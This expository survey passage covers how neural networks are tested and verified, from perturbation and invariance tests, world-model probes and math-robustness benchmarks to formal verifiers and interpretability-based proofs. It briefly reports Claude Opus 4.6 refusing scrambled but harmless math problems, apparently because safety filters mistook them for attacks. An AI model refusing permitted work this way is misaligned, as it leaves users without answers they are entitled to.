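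The tester therefore has to find the axes by reading the weights or by searching for errors. Running the gradient search that stays on the sphere doesn't require knowing the axes. The errors it finds help locate them, because inner-sphere errors have most of their squared length on the heavily weighted axes.

### Keeping the right answer or changing it

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) defines two ways to alter an input while keeping track of the right answer. Let f be the model's answer, O the correct answer, x the original input and x* the altered one.

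- **Perturbation test:** the correct answer stays the same, O(x*) = O(x), and the model fails if its answer changes.
- **Invariance test:** the correct answer changes, O(x*) ≠ O(x), and the model fails if its answer stays the same.

They compared the tests on a classifier like the earlier one, except that it ignores the last ten of 500 coordinates instead of only the last. Its threshold is halfway between the lengths of the longest inner training point and the shortest outer one, measured over the other 490 coordinates.

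The perturbation test starts with a point on the outer sphere. It shrinks the 490 visible coordinates until their length falls below the threshold, then enlarges the ten hidden coordinates until the point is back on the outer sphere, at length 1.3, where the classifier now labels it "inner". The invariance test starts with a point on the inner sphere and moves it to the outer sphere by enlarging only the hidden coordinates, and the classifier still labels it "inner". With a threshold of about 1.13, a typical point has to move about 0.5 in the perturbation test and 0.7 in the invariance test.

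Each test works from only one of the two spheres. The visible part of an inner-sphere point can't be longer than 1, so moving the point along that sphere can't bring it to the threshold. The visible part of a correctly classified outer-sphere point is longer than 1, so changing only the hidden coordinates can't move the point onto the inner sphere.

Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that a full account of a model's failures needs both tests. In this example, however, both find the same errors, outer-sphere points that the classifier labels "inner". The tests differ in where they start, so someone who had only inner-sphere points and used only the perturbation test would find nothing wrong.

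The choice also matters in training, because a network that learns to ignore small changes may ignore some that affect the correct answer. To examine this, the researchers altered MNIST digits to resemble a different digit and showed them to 40 people. People saw a different digit in 55% of cases when the alteration could change a few pixels by any amount, and in 21% when it could change every pixel slightly.

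On images where changing a few pixels changed people's answers, an ordinary network agreed with people 54% of the time, while a network designed to resist such changes agreed 38% of the time. But another robust method reached 58%, and on images altered the other way, the ordinary network agreed with people 0% of the time, no better than the robust networks. These results show that resistance to small changes can come with excessive invariance, but not that it always does.

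### A model that predicts orbits but not forces

A tester can also ask the network a different question about the same inputs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It read the coordinates of up to ten planets at regular intervals and predicted the next ones. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the planets don't move.

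Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its sun:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network predicted orbits by working out masses and distances, a little further training should teach it to output forces. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on the true force vectors at 1% of the recorded points on the orbits of our own solar system. Its force predictions for the other points were poor.

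They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. To find the law its predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five random samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't include distance.

As a control, the researchers used a simple method that receives the true masses, positions and velocities and predicts from the two most similar examples. They gave it the same training examples as the network, and symbolic regression on its predictions found Newton's law in all five samples. This shows that the examples contained enough information and that symbolic regression worked. The control had an advantage, though, because the network had to work out the masses and distances for itself.

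In a smaller experiment, three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received 450 positions from an orbit and the force at ten of them, but were not told that the numbers were forces. Most of their force predictions for the other positions were poor. Newton's law appears throughout the text such models learn from, so the failure was in applying it to unlabelled numbers.

### The inductive bias probe

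One new task could be unusually hard for reasons that have nothing to do with physics. The inductive bias probe, the paper's main method, uses many tasks instead. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to adopt one kind of rule when the examples fit several. The simplest version of the probe works as follows:

1. Choose the underlying states that should matter, such as the arrangement of pieces in a board game.
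2. Create 100 small data sets of 100 examples each. In each set, give every state a random label of 0 or 1, so that inputs with the same state always share a label.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each data set.
4. Compare the copies' predictions on new inputs.

Two scores summarise the results. In both, m(x) is a fine-tuned copy's prediction for input x, and φ(x) is the state that x leads to:

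R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = P( m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

The first score is high if inputs with the same state get the same prediction, and the second is high if inputs with different states get different predictions. The researchers rescale both so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. A network that gave every input the same prediction would do perfectly on the first and fail the second.

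Because orbits have continuous states, the researchers measured how well the prediction for one input could substitute for the prediction for another across all 100 copies. They compared this with a control that was given the true states. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states. A network pretrained only on two-body systems with comparable masses still did poorly, even when it was given two values from every test orbit. The force law implied by its predictions was F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

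They also tested Othello, a board game in which the state is the position of all the pieces. A transformer trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal next move, but it scored only 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe. The same type of network without any training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84.

In another experiment in the paper, the task was to say which colour had more pieces on the board. The transformer trained on games reached 96% accuracy, and the untrained one reached 75%. Game training had evidently taught the network something useful about the board that the probe's scores did not reflect.

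This is partly because the networks tended to merge boards that allow the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often misplaced pieces in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. The original training rewarded only the next move, so it did little to make the network distinguish such boards. Similarly, the loss in the spheres task does little to correct coefficients whose errors cancel.

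The probe can test only the states that someone proposes. A poor score shows that a network does not generalise according to those states, but it does not show what the network uses instead.

### Was the gravity test fair?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure partly to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a separate list of learned numbers. These lists started out random, so the network had to use its training data to learn that neighbouring bins are close together in space.

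Liu and colleagues found that the published network had only partly learned this. The best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from its bin's numbers explained 86% of the variation (R² = 0.86). A network that represents positions this imprecisely can't compute distances accurately, let alone a force that depends on the square of the distance.

They therefore fed the coordinates in as continuous numbers. Vafa's team had tried this too, but it worked worse than bins. According to the reply, this was because small prediction errors build up when the network uses its own outputs as inputs. Adding random noise to the inputs during training taught the network to correct such errors, and continuous numbers then worked better.

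What the network learned also depended on how many past positions it could see.

| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions are enough to calculate the next one from Newton's laws, because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. With 100 positions, the network could fit an ellipse and continue along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The ellipse method also predicted distant positions more accurately.

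This is a plausible explanation of the original failure, but the test was easier than the original one. Each simulated system had one planet, the sun's pull had the same strength in every system, and the time between positions was always the same. The force therefore depended only on the planet's position. The R² values show that the force is present in the network's internal values, whereas Vafa's team had tested which law a network applies after fine-tuning.

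The reply also changes what the original failure means. An ellipse correctly describes an orbit, so a network that fits ellipses can have a correct rule for orbits and still fail a test about forces, because its rule doesn't carry over to that different question.

### A faithful map and wrong turns

A network can also fail on unusual inputs even when it has the knowledge it needs. In 2024, Vafa and co-authors trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. The best transformer chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But a street map reconstructed from its routes contained many streets that do not exist, and it made many more illegal turns when forced to take detours. The researchers concluded that the network had not come close to learning the real map.

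Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside that network. From its internal values, they could identify 99.6% of the 4,516 intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They then inserted the internal pattern for one intersection, supplied a legal turn and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection's pattern grew most for 77% of streets and was among the top five for 93%.

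The errors came from overlap between the directions that represent intersections in the network's internal space. Most of the variation among the 4,516 directions fits into 244 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular, and an active intersection partly activates others. The true intersection normally has the strongest signal, but that signal weakens when the taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its destination. Another intersection's signal can then become stronger and lead the network to favour a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position.

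This situation is rare in training. States with at least 60 turns made and at least 20 still needed made up 0.1% of states in ordinary routes, but 5.4% in the test that produced the spurious map. In that test, 8.5% of routes included an illegal turn. Removing the interference from the network's internal values cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of error.

As in the spheres network, unwanted contributions are harmless on ordinary inputs but determine the answer on unusual ones. The network had learned the streets correctly, however, so the reconstructed map poorly reflected what it had learned. Only the internal measurements could show whether the network had a wrong map or was failing to keep track of its position.

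### Reworded and rewritten mathematics problems

Researchers also alter the questions they give to language models, usually in mathematics, where it is easiest to be sure of the right answer. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, started from all 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam competition, an American contest for university students. They made two kinds of change, which resemble the perturbation and invariance tests. One only renamed the variables, so the answer stayed the same. The other rewrote the setting so that the answer changed but the main steps of the solution still applied.

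Across 18 models, even the most damaging type of new name lowered the median model's score by only about two percentage points. Rewriting lowered it by about ten points, and some of the strongest models lost more.

| Model | Original problems | Rewritten problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 38.6% |

Hao and colleagues interpret this as difficulty carrying a plan over to a new setting. Their evidence is that showing a model the start of an expert solution helped after it had failed on a renamed problem, but made no significant difference on rewritten problems.

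However, some rewritten problems may be harder than the originals. In the paper's main example, about the shape of a buoy, the original answer is a ratio of 2√5/5, while the rewritten version requires finding the root of a cubic equation. Models may also have seen some of the original problems in training, which would raise their scores on those problems.

Some newer models lost little accuracy when changes only disguised a problem. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used 13 methods, such as reversing words or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid, to scramble problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for American school students. They always told the model how to undo the change. Average accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for two smaller open-weight models.

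Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack. Refusals don't show whether the model could have solved the problems, so most of the drop is not evidence of fragile reasoning.

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4's thinking mode, which reasons at length before answering, lost an average of 14.7 percentage points when the questions contained simulated typing errors. This was the largest drop among the frontier configurations tested. The paper concludes that reasoning makes the damage from such errors worse.

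Lost information could explain part of it. Scrambled text with a decoding rule still contains every character, but hitting a wrong key can destroy one. Errors that only swapped letters did much less harm. In standard mode, GPT-5.4's score on a set of yes-or-no questions fell by 11 points with keyboard slips and by one point with swaps. Each score comes from only 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be chance.

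Ordinary rewording can also cause errors. *GSM-SEM* (2026) changes the wording of grade-school problems but keeps the calculation and the answer. Models scored lower on the new versions, and the drop was only slightly smaller for models built for reasoning. Some mistakes looked like a familiar method applied in the wrong place. In a problem about laying a table, for instance, models counted spoons that the cook had already used. Some rewordings raised scores because they cleared up an ambiguity in the original.

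These experiments show that a model's accuracy on standard problems can overstate its accuracy on close variants, by an amount that depends heavily on the type of change. They don't show whether terms inside the models cancel.

### Missing data, and what a pass covers

A network may fail on altered inputs because it was trained on too little data of the right kind. The quadratic network failed for this reason, and it became perfect when Gilmer and colleagues trained it on 50 million points instead of one million.

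One can check whether a shortage of examples explains a model's poor scores by supplying more examples and testing again. In the Othello experiment, Vafa's team raised the number of examples per data set from 100 to 500. The transformer became better at distinguishing different boards (its D-IB rose from 0.62 to 0.85) but less consistent when different sequences of moves led to the same board (its R-IB fell from 0.70 to 0.58). A shortage of examples therefore doesn't fully explain its poor scores.

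Passing such a test shows only that the network answers correctly under the changes tried. For example, tripling the variance on 250 axes would not expose the single incorrect coefficient of 1.2 in the earlier network, even if the faulty axis were one of them. That axis would still hold only about 0.3% of a point's squared length, and the network gives a wrong answer only when it holds more than half.

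Inputs that expose one network may also fail to expose another whose high and low coefficients lie along different axes. The second network would perform about as well on them as on random points, so it could pass the test with coefficients that are just as wrong.

When a model passes more kinds of test, people can rely on its predictions for a wider range of inputs. But passing them does not show that the model works the way the phenomenon does, a point Oh and Jin make about prediction in general. For example, the two orbit networks both predict where a planet will go, but only one uses the force that moves it.

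## Reading the weights and proving correctness

Anyone who has the weights of a quadratic network can find out whether it is perfect without running it on a single input. Every coefficient has to lie between 1/R² and 1, so it is enough to calculate the coefficients and look at them:

1. Multiply the transpose of the hidden weight matrix by the matrix itself, which gives the symmetric matrix S = W₁ᵀW₁.
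2. Find the eigenvalues of S. An eigenvector is a vector whose direction S leaves unchanged, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which S stretches it. The eigenvalues of S are the squared multipliers dᵢ².
3. Multiply each eigenvalue by w/(−b) to get the coefficients.
4. Check that they all lie between 0.592 and 1.

If every coefficient is within the allowed range, the network is right on every point of both spheres. If a coefficient is too high, the network makes an error on its eigenvector scaled to length 1. If it is too low, the error occurs at length 1.3. For the 1,000-unit network in 500 dimensions, this check takes a few hundred million multiplications. Running the network on 20 million test points takes about 10 trillion and can't rule out errors on other points.

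### A worked example in two dimensions

One example is a network with two inputs and three hidden units, which compute 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂. Their squares add up to 5x₁² + 5x₂² + 2x₁x₂, so S has the rows (5, 1) and (1, 5). Its eigenvalues are 6, along x₁ = x₂, and 4, along x₁ = −x₂. With w = 1, whether the network is perfect depends on the constant b.

| b | Coefficients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −5.5 | 1.09 and 0.73 | Wrong on a third of the inner circle |
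| −6.5 | 0.92 and 0.62 | Right everywhere |
| −7.5 | 0.80 and 0.53 | Wrong on 31% of the outer circle |

With b = −5.5, the network is correct at all eight points where the coordinate axes cross the two circles, so testing only those points would miss an error at (0.71, 0.71). The eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.09 points to that error.

Any b between −6.76 and −6 makes this network perfect.

### Why the check does not carry over

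The check requires knowing the right rule, and nobody can write that rule down for photographs. The permitted range comes from the radii of the spheres, not from the weights.

It also depends on being able to judge each coefficient separately. The axes are perpendicular, so a point can lie entirely on one of them, and its answer then depends only on that axis's coefficient. The coefficients are also unique, because a symmetric matrix has only one set of eigenvalues.

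A ReLU network has no such list, even on the spheres task. Each unit is on for some inputs and off for others, and the network follows a different linear formula for each combination of on and off units. The two-layer network that Gilmer and colleagues trained has 2,000 hidden units, so there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ conceivable combinations. They note that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so a method that is fast for every network is unlikely.

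### What a verifier proves

Formal verification tools try to prove statements about such networks anyway. A tool takes in a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. It proves that the output condition holds for every input that meets the input condition, finds such an input for which it fails, or stops without an answer.

The leading tools bound every value in the network, layer by layer. Suppose unit A computes ReLU(x + 2), unit B computes ReLU(x + 1), and the output is A − B. If x lies between 0 and 1, A lies between 2 and 3 and B between 1 and 2. Subtracting these ranges puts the output between 0 and 2, although it is always 1. A better method keeps the formulas and subtracts those, which gives (x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1.

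The same loss would make the simplest bounds useless on the spheres. In a perfect network whose 500 coefficients are all 0.8, the total is 0.8 at every point on the inner sphere, because the squared coordinates add up to 1. Bounding the terms separately uses only the fact that each squared coordinate lies between 0 and 1, so it puts the total anywhere between 0 and 400.

If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tool splits it into cases, such as one where a certain unit is on and another where it is off. It bounds each case separately and keeps splitting until it has an answer or runs out of time.

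*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verification tools performed. Eleven teams took part, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

| Network | Parameters | Statement to prove |
|---|---|---|
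| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state within set limits (2–6 dimensions) |
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice follows set rules over ranges of five inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Residual networks for small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | The label stays the same under small pixel changes |
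| VGG16, for large photographs | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and 150,528 pixels change |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This rate is little evidence of how the tool would do on arbitrary networks, because people chose problems that tools might solve in minutes. The vision transformers, for example, had only two or three layers.

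The certificates for control systems are the most similar to the eigenvalue check, since they cover a whole space of inputs. Most of the other problems concern only inputs close to one example. A proof for one of these problems shows that the network gives all those inputs the same label. It doesn't show that the label is correct or that it changes where it should, so a network that gave every photograph the same label would pass all of these robustness checks.

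Even robustness proofs take a lot of computation. For one CIFAR-10 network trained to make verification easier, α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% of test images kept their correct label when pixel values changed by up to 2/255. A wider version classified more unaltered images correctly (85.4% against 83.5%), but the tool proved robustness for only 60.3% of test images. It reached its 1,000-second limit on 14.3% of the wider network's images, compared with 6.6% for the other network. Because these cases are unresolved, the wider network could be the more robust of the two.

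Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Vibecheck, which settled 3,108 problems and came second, gave none, although its developers had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write it in two months. The organisers eventually want tools to supply proofs that other software can check.

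Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an answer very close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. The eigenvalue check has the same problem when a coefficient is very close to 1.

### Proofs built from an explanation

General-purpose verifiers use a network's weights but no explanation of how it solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such an explanation could shorten a proof of the network's performance. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

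Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy. The models averaged 99.92%, and each proof took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

The researchers then found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers in the sequence hardly matters. Because the output is a weighted mixture, a model that is right on certain simple sequences must also be right on the more varied sequences made from the same numbers, so checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough.

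| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat attention as depending mainly on a number's size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times less computation than the full check, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The shortest proof guarantees a much lower accuracy because the explanation it relies on is only approximately true. Wherever that explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst-case values.

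*Evaluating Explanations* describes the general scheme as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. The bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, but a bad explanation leads to a weak bound, so the bound also measures the explanation's quality. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter for models whose attention followed the simple size rule more closely.

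### Small errors that a proof cannot cancel

The main obstacle was what the researchers call structureless noise. A model's attention depends on a product of several matrices, and a simple approximation of the whole product was very accurate. Approximating each matrix separately also gave small errors, but the proof had to assume that these errors combined in the worst possible way. This made the bound on the total error orders of magnitude too large, so the resulting guarantee was useless. The real errors mostly did not build up, but nobody had a short argument for why.

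The quadratic network has a calculable version of the same difficulty. Knowing only that its 500 coefficients lie between 0.4 and 1.2 guarantees nothing about accuracy, since they could all be 1.2, and the network would then misclassify the entire inner sphere.

Knowing the coefficients' average as well as their range changes that. If the average is 0.8, the Chernoff bound on the error rate is highest when half of the coefficients are 0.4 and half are 1.2, as in the invented network. Any network with this range and average therefore errs on at most 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the inner sphere and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the outer one. The average is easy to compute, since it is the sum of the squares of all 500,000 hidden weights, multiplied by w/(−b) and divided by 500.

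A proof can use the cancellation of errors if it includes a fact about how they combine and a known distribution of inputs. It then guarantees an error rate, not the answer for any particular input. For larger networks, the fact about how errors combine is usually missing. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for the typical case. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has since pursued such estimates.

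Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations of many layers with one set of features. The bound on the error after layer l is

εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + (new error in layer l)

where Kₗ is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If K were 3 in each of ten layers, an early error could count 59,000 times over. On a small model that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for a single layer but not for the whole model.

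### Parts that push towards wrong answers

A component that lowers the score of the right answer can be part of a method that always gives the right answer, even though it looks like a fault when someone reads the network part by part. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network with 512 hidden neurons that adds two numbers x and y and gives the remainder after division by 23. The network is right on all 529 pairs.

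Each neuron's weights follow a cosine wave with a frequency ω and a phase φ. The researchers replaced the trained network's ReLU units with squaring ones, which left its accuracy at 100% and simplified the analysis. A neuron's contribution to the score of a possible answer j is then proportional to

cos²(ω(x − y)/2) · [1 + cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ)] · cos(ωj + 2φ)

Only the last factor depends on j. It does not contain x or y, and the other factors are never negative. Each neuron therefore raises the scores of the same answers for every question, and x and y only determine by how much. For example, a neuron with the lowest frequency and a phase of zero always raises the score of 0 the most, even for 3 + 5, where it lowers the score of the correct answer, 8.

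If the phases are spread evenly, about half of the neurons lower the right answer's score on any given question. Their effect is weak because the factor in square brackets is below 1 for exactly those neurons. The neurons that raise the score contribute about eight times as much in total. He, Wang and colleagues prove that when frequencies, phases and strengths are evenly balanced, everything cancels except the peak at the right answer and two smaller peaks. For 3 + 5, the number 8 scores 10.5 units, 6 and 10 score 4.75, and all other numbers score −1.

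This cancellation comes from the balance of the weights, so it holds for every pair of numbers. On the spheres, it also depends on the input's length being spread over many axes. Incorrect terms are therefore a defect only if they fail to cancel on some input that the network has to handle.

Training may favour this arrangement. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that in wide enough networks with squaring units, each neuron must use a single frequency to achieve the largest worst-case margin for a given size of weights, under a particular measure of that size. The margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong one. Weights without this structure can also give the right answer to every sum, but with a smaller margin.

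### The parts depend on the division

A part's contribution also depends on how one divides the network. In the two-dimensional example, the squares of the hidden values add up to 4.04 for the input (0.6, −0.8), and there are several ways to break this total down.

| Division | Contributions |
|---|---|
| By hidden unit | 1.44, 0.04 and 2.56 |
| By eigenvector | 0.12 and 3.92 |
| By coordinate, with the mixed term 2x₁x₂ separate | 1.80, 3.20 and −0.96 |

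All three divisions are correct. Only the last contains a part that lowers the total, and nothing in the network determines how to split that part between x₁ and x₂. The eigenvectors are the useful division for checking correctness because real inputs can isolate each one. No prompt activates just one of a language model's heuristic neurons, so they can't be checked individually in this way.

Even the number of parts found in the same network can depend on the success rate researchers require. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read their input step by step, to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. All 30 were always right. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries this information, by copying the units' values from a run on another input and checking whether the answer changed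 to match. With a required success rate of 90%, the smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In one language model, the count at a 95% requirement went from two attention heads to three and back during the second half of training.

Removing a part to see what it does can also mislead, because other components may compensate for the missing one, so an important part can look dispensable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, lists this "hydra effect" as a complication. According to the review, there is a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing safety.

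### A correct reading of a false cue

An explanation can be accurate even when the model it describes relies on the wrong features. Oh and Jin discuss networks that detected a viral lung infection from chest X-rays and did well on held-out images. Maps of the influential regions highlighted the edges of the image and the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Researchers confirmed the markers' influence by swapping them between images of infected and uninfected patients, which changed the output much more than swapping a random patch of the same size.

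The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps correctly showed what the networks used, but they displayed a marker the same way as a cloudy patch of lung. To recognise the marker as a false cue, someone had to know what the disease looks like and where the images came from.

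Oh and Jin consider whether designers could avoid this by building the right structure into the model. They answer that the designers would then be supplying the knowledge themselves, and that the model could still carry out each step in its own way. For example, the quadratic network's form already assumes that squares are what matter, but it doesn't fix the 500 coefficients.
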